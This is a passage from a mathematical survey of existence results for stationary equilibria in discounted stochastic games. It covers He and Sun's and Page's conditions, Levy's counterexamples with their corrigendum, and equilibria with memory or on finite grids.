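| Public signal added to the state | the original state | 1 |
| Duggan's noisy games | $h$ | 1 |
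| Finite actions, transitions independent of the state | none | one per joint action |
| Mixtures of fixed measures | none | one per measure |
| Endogenous shocks | the state without the shock | one per combination of discrete states and actions |

In the last class, which is new, the distribution of a shock may depend directly on the discrete parts of the previous state and actions, such as which firms entered or left a market. He and Sun use this class to model a duopoly in which only some firms can change their price in a given period. The demand shock may depend on prices and on which firms could change them, in the current and previous periods. With 100 possible prices, the decomposition has 300 million terms, but the theorem requires only that the number be finite.

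One could instead add the earlier period's data to the state and apply Duggan's theorem. But the resulting strategies could depend on data that no longer affect payoffs, so they would not be stationary in the original game.

A single state with positive probability cannot be split as noise can, so He and Sun's second theorem allows countably many such states and imposes the condition only on the others. Its proof treats these states as Fink did, with strategies as part of the fixed point, and uses convexified payoffs at all the others.

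### In what sense the condition is minimal

He and Sun show that the replacement step fails if either part of the condition is dropped. Suppose first that there is a $\mathcal G$-atom $D$, that the available payoffs on $D$ are 0 and 1, and that the convexified selection is ½ there. A replacement would have to equal 1 on a subset $D_2$ of $D$ that contains half the measure of $E \cap D$ for every event $E$ in $\mathcal G$. Because $D$ is a $\mathcal G$-atom, $D_2$ itself equals $E \cap D$ for some such $E$. It would then have half its own measure, which is impossible because its measure is positive.

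The sum must also be finite. No set has probability ½ under every density in the infinite family $1, 2z, 3z^2, 4z^3$ and so on. The indicator function of such a set would have the same moments as the constant function ½, so it would equal ½ almost everywhere, but an indicator takes only the values 0 and 1. He and Sun prove the corresponding result for another infinite family of densities.

Normal noise runs into this obstacle. Suppose the state is a real number and the next state is a drift $m$ plus a standard normal variable. Relative to the standard normal distribution, its density is

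$$e^{ms' - m^2/2} = e^{-m^2/2}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{m^k (s')^k}{k!},$$

an infinite sum of fixed functions of $s'$. If the drift takes every value in some interval, no set of next states has probability ½ under all the drifts, so He and Sun's condition fails. Their theorem therefore does not apply to many of the games that Mavroforas and Roosta study, although Nowak's theorem on approximate equilibria does. With several coordinates, a single one with constant drift is enough to restore the condition, because that coordinate is pure noise.

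The condition is minimal for one method of proof, but games that violate it can still have stationary equilibria. Turn-taking games have them by Fink's argument, no matter how their densities vary with the state. So do the games with strategic complementarities that Balbus and colleagues solve by monotone iteration.

### A condition on the payoffs

*On K-Class Discounted Stochastic Games* (Page, 2016) puts the condition on the equilibrium payoffs instead of the transitions. It starts from fixed-point theorems for sets that are merely contractible, meaning that one can shrink the set continuously to a point without leaving it. The functions on the unit interval that take only the values 0 and 1 form such a set. Setting every function to 1 on the interval from 0 to $t$, and letting $t$ grow from 0 to 1, shrinks the set to the constant 1, and every function along the way still takes only the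 values 0 and 1.

The remaining problem is closedness, which Page handles with a theorem of Komlós. Every bounded sequence of value functions has a subsequence whose running averages converge at almost every state, and the running averages of any further subsequence converge to the same limit. This limit is called a K-limit of the original sequence. Page proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if $R$ contains a part, nonempty for every $v$, that includes all its K-limits.

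In the project game, $R$ as a whole does not have this property, because the digit functions have the constant 1 as their K-limit. But the payoffs from both players joining vary continuously with $v$, so they form a part of $R$ that does have it. This remains true if the state follows a random walk with normal steps that the players cannot influence. He and Sun's condition fails in that game because the drift takes every value. Page's condition therefore holds in some games that He and Sun's excludes.

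Page shows that noisy games, and games whose transition densities depend only on information without a $\mathcal G$-atom, always contain a suitable part. For other games, the condition is harder to check than He and Sun's, because it involves the equilibria of the one-shot games for every possible $v$ rather than only the transitions. It excludes one-shot games whose equilibria form a closed loop, because such a loop cannot shrink to a point within itself. According to Page, such loops underlie the known examples of games without a stationary equilibrium.

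## Discounted games with no stationary equilibrium: Levy's examples

Without conditions of this kind, a game with a continuum of states may have no stationary equilibrium. For decades nobody knew whether that could happen. In 1973 Sobel published a proof that stationary equilibria exist for general state spaces, but Federgruen found a flaw in it. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gave two counterexamples. One is a game on infinite strings with deterministic transitions. The other, in which transitions have densities, contained an error, and a new game with eight players replaced it in 2015.

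### A game on infinite strings

Suppose at first that there are infinitely many players, one for each generation $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ A state is a pair $(n,y)$, where $y = (y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots)$ is an infinite string of +1s and −1s. In state $(n,y)$ only Player $n$ has a choice, between Left and Right. One action ends the game. The other moves play to $(n+1, Ty)$, where $Ty$ is the string $y$ without its first entry. Player $n$ earns rewards only in its own state and the next one:

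| First entry | Action | Active player gets | Previous player gets | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Left | 0 | $1/\gamma$ | continues |
| +1 | Right | 0.3 | 0 | ends |
| −1 | Left | 0.7 | $1/\gamma$ | ends |
| −1 | Right | 0 | 0 | continues |

The previous player receives the reward $1/\gamma$ one stage after moving, so it is worth 1 at the time of the move. Continuing is therefore worth $\ell$ to the active player if the next player would play Left with probability $\ell$.

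When the first entry is +1, Left is worth $\ell$ and Right is worth 0.3, so if the next player is sure to play one action, the active player wants to play the same one. When the first entry is −1, Left is worth 0.7 and Right is worth $\ell$, so the active player wants to play the opposite action.

For example, let the string begin −1, +1, −1, −1, and suppose Player 4 plays Left. Then Player 3 plays Right, Player 2 Left, Player 1 Left and Player 0 Right. Player 0 does the opposite of Player 4 because there is an odd number of −1s between them.

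### Why no stationary rule fits

Every state with $n \ge 1$ has two predecessors, whose strings differ only in the first entry. The player at the +1 predecessor is indifferent only if $\ell = 0.3$, and the player at the −1 predecessor only if $\ell = 0.7$. Since $\ell$ cannot equal both, at least one of the two players has a strict preference.

Now suppose the game has a stationary equilibrium. Draw the string by tossing a fair coin for each entry, and let $p_n$ be the probability that Player $n$ randomises in state $(n,y)$. Player $n$ randomises only if Player $n+1$ also randomises in the next state, because otherwise $\ell$ is 0 or 1 and Player $n$ strictly prefers one action. In addition, $y_0$ has to be the one value, if there is any, that makes Player $n$ indifferent. The remaining string $Ty$ is random in the same way as $y$ and independent of $y_0$, so

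$$p_n \le \tfrac12\, p_{n+1} \le \tfrac14\, p_{n+2} \le \dots \le 2^{-k}\, p_{n+k}$$

for every $k$. Hence $p_n = 0$, and at almost every string the players do not randomise.

Let $f_n(y)$ be 1 if Player $n$ plays Left and −1 if Player $n$ plays Right. Matching at +1 and mismatching at −1 means that, at almost every string,

$$f_n(y) = y_0\, f_{n+1}(Ty) = y_0 y_1 \cdots y_{k-1}\, f_{n+k}(T^k y).$$

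Changing any single entry of $y$, however far along, therefore reverses Player $n$'s action. In effect, each player must know whether the number of −1s in the whole string is even or odd, but an infinite random string contains infinitely many −1s.

No measurable function reverses in this way. A measurable function of a random string is nearly a function of finitely many entries, so for some $k$ there is a function $g$ of the first $k$ entries that equals $f_n$ with probability above ¾. Flipping the next entry, $y_k$, gives a string with the same distribution as the original, so $g$ and $f_n$ also agree at the flipped string with probability above ¾. But the flip leaves $g$ unchanged and reverses $f_n$, so $g$ equals $-f_n$ at the original string with probability above ¾. This is a contradiction, because $g$ cannot equal both $f_n$ and $-f_n$ at the same string, so the two probabilities cannot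 add up to more than 1.

Levy derives the contradiction differently. Swapping two entries of the string changes either none of them or two, so the action stays the same. Since the entries are independent coin tosses and no finite reordering affects the action, the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law implies that Left has probability 0 or 1. But flipping the first entry always changes the action, so Left has probability ½.

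### Finitely many players and small errors

To use only $M$ players, Levy lets the generations repeat, so that Player 0 follows Player $M-1$ and each player returns after $M$ stages. Levy chooses $M$ large enough that the rewards from then on are together worth less than 1/40. Eight players are enough at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and 58 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

These distant rewards widen the thresholds 0.3 and 0.7 into narrow ranges. At a first entry of +1, a player may now be close to indifferent when $\ell$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, and at −1 when it is between 0.6 and 0.8. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one predecessor still has a clear preference. The rest of the proof works if "does not randomise" is replaced with "plays one action with probability above 97.5 per cent".

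The same slack allows for small mistakes by the players. The game has no stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/800, on a scale where the largest reward is $1/\gamma$. The same is true of any game whose rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are close enough to this game's. In an earlier version of the work, *A Discounted Stochastic Game with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, Levy (2012) therefore calls this a strong nonexistence result.

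The game has perfect information and deterministic transitions, so neither simultaneous moves nor hidden information causes the failure. Discontinuity in the model does not cause it either, because the set of states is compact and the rewards are continuous in the state. Only one player acts in each state, so there are no actions to correlate and a public signal does not help.

Letting strategies depend on the date does not restore equilibrium from every state and date, because the inequality $p_n \le \tfrac12 p_{n+1}$ also holds from one date to the next. A weaker equilibrium in Markov strategies exists, in which the first player ends the game at once and the second would play Right, but it relies on choices that later players would not want to make. Levy removes it by letting play continue with a small probability even after an action that would otherwise end the game.

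### The second example and its error

Transitions in the string game have no densities, so the game leaves open whether stationary equilibria always exist under the usual assumptions of the existence literature. Levy had announced a counterexample with densities in a discussion paper, *A Discounted Stochastic Game with No Stationary Equilibria*, and published one in 2013. The published example used a two-player one-off game by Kohlberg and Mertens with six pure equilibria. Mixtures of neighbouring equilibria join the six into a closed loop.

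Levy's construction attached a slightly altered game to each point of the loop. The proof required all equilibria of the altered game to lie far from that point. Andrew McLennan found that one altered game had more equilibria than the three Levy had listed. At one of the additional equilibria, a third player's reward is close to −1, but the proof required it to be close to 1.

Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, explain why the construction would have failed with any other starting game. A theorem of McLennan's about fixed points, part of the theory behind the existence proofs, implies that however one attaches small alterations to the points of such a set, some point's altered game has an equilibrium corresponding to that point.

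Levy devised the replacement. A July 2014 draft still contained the Kohlberg–Mertens game, but in a different role. The final version uses a smaller game whose equilibria form a path instead of a loop.

### How the eight-player game works

The states are the numbers $t$ from 0 to 1. State 1 is absorbing and has zero reward. From any other state, play either jumps to state 1 or, with probability at most 1/16, continues to a state drawn uniformly from $[t,1]$, so the state never decreases. Rewards shrink in proportion to $1-t$.

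| Players | What they do |
|---|---|
| C and C′ | Have opposite rewards and play matching pennies; influence whether play continues |
| D and D′ | The same, separately from C and C′ |
| E and F | Earn rewards by guessing which way C and D lean in their matching pennies |
| A and B | Play a small game that E's and F's actions alter slightly; their choices largely fix C's and D's rewards |

If C expects to gain from continuing, C′ expects to lose the same amount. This slightly shifts the equilibrium of their matching pennies game, so C plays the action that favours continuing with probability $\tfrac12 + c/16$, where $c$ is C's expected payoff if play continues. E and F respond to the direction of this shift. Their actions select one of four slightly altered versions of A and B's game, each with a single equilibrium. That equilibrium gives C and D rewards opposite in sign to the payoffs they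 expect if play continues.

To see why this is impossible in a stationary equilibrium, let $v(t)$ be the pair of values of C and D at $t$, and let

$$w(t) = \int_t^1 v(s)\,ds,$$

which has the same sign as their expected future payoffs. The current reward makes up most of $v(t)$, because play continues so rarely. So $v(t)$ points against $w(t)$, meaning that the inner product $v(t)\cdot w(t)$ is negative. Since $w' = -v$,

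$$\frac{d}{dt}\,|w(t)|^2 = -2\, v(t)\cdot w(t) > 0$$

wherever $w(t)$ is not zero. The length of $w$ would have to grow as $t$ approaches 1, but $w(1) = 0$. The only way out is for $w$ to be zero everywhere, which requires C and D to have value zero at almost every state. The game between A and B rules that out:

| A's action, B's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A and B get 1, (−1, 1) | A and B get 1, (1, 1) | A and B get 0, (0, 0) |
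| Down | A and B get 0, (0, 0) | A and B get 1, (1, −1) | A and B get 1, (−1, −1) |

C's and D's rewards are the negatives of the numbers in brackets, up to a small correction. The equilibria are the four cells where A and B get 1, together with the mixtures of neighbouring cells. The bracketed pairs at these equilibria trace three sides of a square around $(0,0)$ and never come near its centre. At every state $t$ below 1, C's or D's value is therefore at least $\tfrac{11}{16}(1-t)$ in absolute value.

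The missing fourth side of the square causes one difficulty when D expects exactly zero from the future and C expects a loss. F is then indifferent and may mix between the alterations that lead to $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The equilibria connecting these two points run along the other three sides, where the first coordinate can be 1, so C's reward could have the wrong sign.

To avoid such ties, Levy rotates the directions that E and F respond to by an amount $\varrho(t)$ that varies with the state as erratically as a Brownian path. The direction of $w(t)$ has a derivative at almost every $t$, so it can coincide with the rotated directions only on a null set. The rewards are still continuous in the state because a Brownian path is continuous.

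The construction needs both C and D. With C alone, if small alterations to the game could give C either 1 or −1, then by a theorem of Browder and Mas-Colell some nearby game would have an equilibrium giving C exactly 0.

The eight-player game has finitely many actions, a compact set of states, and continuous rewards and transitions with densities, but no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor. So existence can fail even when continuity in the state is added to the usual assumptions. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak observe that existence still fails if one only requires an equilibrium from a random starting state drawn from a suitable distribution.

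The game violates He and Sun's condition because the density of the next state jumps at the current state $t$. The values of these densities at the next state, taken over all $t$, determine that state exactly, so no noise is left for the players to use.

### Equilibria with memory

The string game has an equilibrium if players remember how many −1s the string has lost since the start. They play Left if that number is even and Right if it is odd. Suppose the rule prescribes Left for the current player. If the first entry is +1, the next player will also play Left, and the current player does best to match. If it is −1, the next player will play Right, and the current player does best to do the opposite. Left is therefore the best reply in both cases. Players can always follow this rule because only finitely many entries have been removed, whereas a stationary rule would need the parity of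 the number of −1s among the infinitely many entries that remain.

In Levy's wording, each player reacts to what the previous player did, not to what the rule prescribed. That version fails when the rule prescribes Left for a player who faces a −1, because playing Right would induce the next player to play Left, and the player who deviated would earn 1 instead of 0.7.

Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when strategies may depend on past play. Their theorem covers any measurable state space and compact action sets, provided that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. It therefore covers both of Levy's games, whose action sets are finite. The equilibria are subgame-perfect, so they contain no empty threats.

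Like Gan and Majumdar's algorithm, the proof starts from a box $N_0(s)$ of payoff vectors at each state and shrinks it. Let $N_{k+1}(s)$ contain the Nash payoffs of the one-shot games at $s$ whose continuation values come from a measurable selection from $N_k$, together with the payoffs of limits of such games. The sets shrink to a nonempty limit $N_\infty(s)$. Players can achieve any payoff in $N_\infty(s)$ today if they can achieve suitable payoffs in $N_\infty$ at tomorrow's state. Their strategies depend only on the current state and a promise, the vector of payoffs they expect from now on.

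The promise cannot be dropped because continuation values in the limiting games may be averages of points in the sets rather than points in them. For a given state and given actions, Lyapunov's theorem gives a selection of actual points with the same expected value. Different states or actions may need different selections, but a stationary equilibrium must use one selection for all of them. Levy (2015), in *Existence of SPE in Discounted Stochastic Games; Revisited and Simplified*, points out that with finitely many actions the selection need not depend on the actions.

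The eight-player game has a two-phase cyclic equilibrium, similar to the five-phase one in the keep/send game. Players need to know only whether the date is even or odd. E and F both play −1 at even dates, which makes C's and D's rewards positive, and 1 at odd dates, which makes them negative. Play continues with such low probability that C's and D's expected future payoffs have the same sign as their rewards at the next stage. Their current rewards therefore always have the opposite sign to their expected future payoffs, as E's and F's incentives require.

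Levy noted that the faulty 2013 game also had equilibria in Markov strategies. It was not known at the time whether every game with densities has such an equilibrium, and two published proofs that they all do were wrong.

### Solutions that are not measurable

The string game also has stationary solutions if strategies need not be measurable. Put two states in the same group if steps of play, taken forwards or backwards, connect them. Every state has one successor and two predecessors, so each group is countable. Each group therefore forms a game with countably many states, which has a stationary equilibrium. Choosing one such equilibrium for each group gives a profile in which no player can gain at any state.

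There are uncountably many groups, and the theorem above implies that no measurable rule makes all the choices. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, uses similar groups to build a non-measurable equilibrium of a related game. He argues for excluding such solutions because nobody can construct the strategies explicitly and because their payoffs have no well-defined expected value. In the string game, the second reason applies only when the starting state is random, because play from a known starting state can reach only countably many states. In the eight-player game, it applies at every stage, since the next state is always random.

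### Why finite approximations do not settle

Every finite version of either game has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. The string game becomes finite if we keep only the first $k$ entries and write +1 in the last place whenever the string shifts. With eight players and $k = 10$, this leaves 8,193 states. Playing Left if the shortened string contains an even number of −1s and Right otherwise is then a stationary equilibrium, because the parity of a finite string is always defined.

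But any two of these rules disagree on half of all strings, so as $k$ grows they converge only weakly, like the binary-digit strategies, to a fair coin toss at every state. The coin toss is not an equilibrium either. If the next player tosses a coin, Left is strictly better whatever the first entry, since $0.5 > 0.3$ and $0.7 > 0.5$.

The finite equilibria are not even approximate equilibria of the original game. In the original game, a player who uses the rule for $k$ is followed by a player whose action also depends on entry $k+1$. The action the rule prescribes is wrong whenever that entry is −1, which is half the time, and the mistake lowers the player's payoff by about 0.3 or 0.7 however large $k$ is.

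In the eight-player game, the approximations do better because transitions have densities. To see what they converge to, we first add a public coin. E and F both play 1 when it shows heads and −1 when it shows tails. C's and D's rewards are then negative or positive with equal odds, so their expected future payoffs are zero and don't tilt their games of matching pennies. E and F are indifferent, so they are willing to follow the coin. These strategies form a stationary equilibrium with a public signal.

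Without a coin, E and F can follow the twentieth binary digit of the state. The positive and negative rewards to the right of any state then almost cancel, so $w(t)$ is within about a millionth of zero and no player has more than a tiny incentive to deviate.

As the discretisation gets finer, the equilibrium values converge weakly to a solution of the convexified problem. The argument about the length of $w$ shows that every such solution gives C and D zero at almost every state. A and B have no one-shot equilibrium with that payoff, so achieving the limit would take a public coin toss, which the original game lacks. Refining a grid and taking a limit therefore cannot prove existence, even when every grid gives a good approximate equilibrium.

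### Bearing on applied models

The string game is the more worrying example for economists who use deterministic transitions. Levy lists early models of fisheries, customer loyalty and taxation that used them. Such models may have no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one, and small changes in the numbers may not create one.

Hellman turned the string game into a two-player game of incomplete information that has no approximate equilibrium. Hellman took this as a warning to modellers, who often replace a large finite game with one that has a continuum of states because it is easier to analyse, even though the existence theorems for finite games do not carry over. Levy's companion paper, *A Cantor Set of Games with No Shift-Homogeneous Equilibrium Selection*, extends the failure to models with overlapping generations and to games with a continuum of players.

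However, both games depend on features that few economic models have. In the string game, the thousandth entry has no effect for a thousand stages and then matters as much as the first entry did. If chance redrew every entry beyond the thousandth at each stage, only finitely many entries would matter at any time, so a stationary equilibrium would exist.

This is consistent with the robustness of the example, which concerns only changes that shift a little probability. Replacing a next state that is certain with a smooth distribution around it, however narrow, shifts all of the probability. The string game therefore does not apply to models in which weather or demand shocks blur the next state.

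The eight-player game has such blurring, but its rewards must vary with the state like a Brownian path. It is also no longer a counterexample if the state includes independent noise, as in Duggan's games, because the players can use the noise as a coin toss.

The examples give little reason to doubt that equilibria exist in models with noise, but they do cast doubt on what those equilibria mean. When noise is added to the eight-player game, the players are in equilibrium only because they condition their behaviour on details of the noise that don't directly affect their payoffs. An economist who solves a model on a grid can test for this dependence by refining the grid. In the string game, for example, adding one entry to the shortened strings reverses the prescribed action at half of the states.
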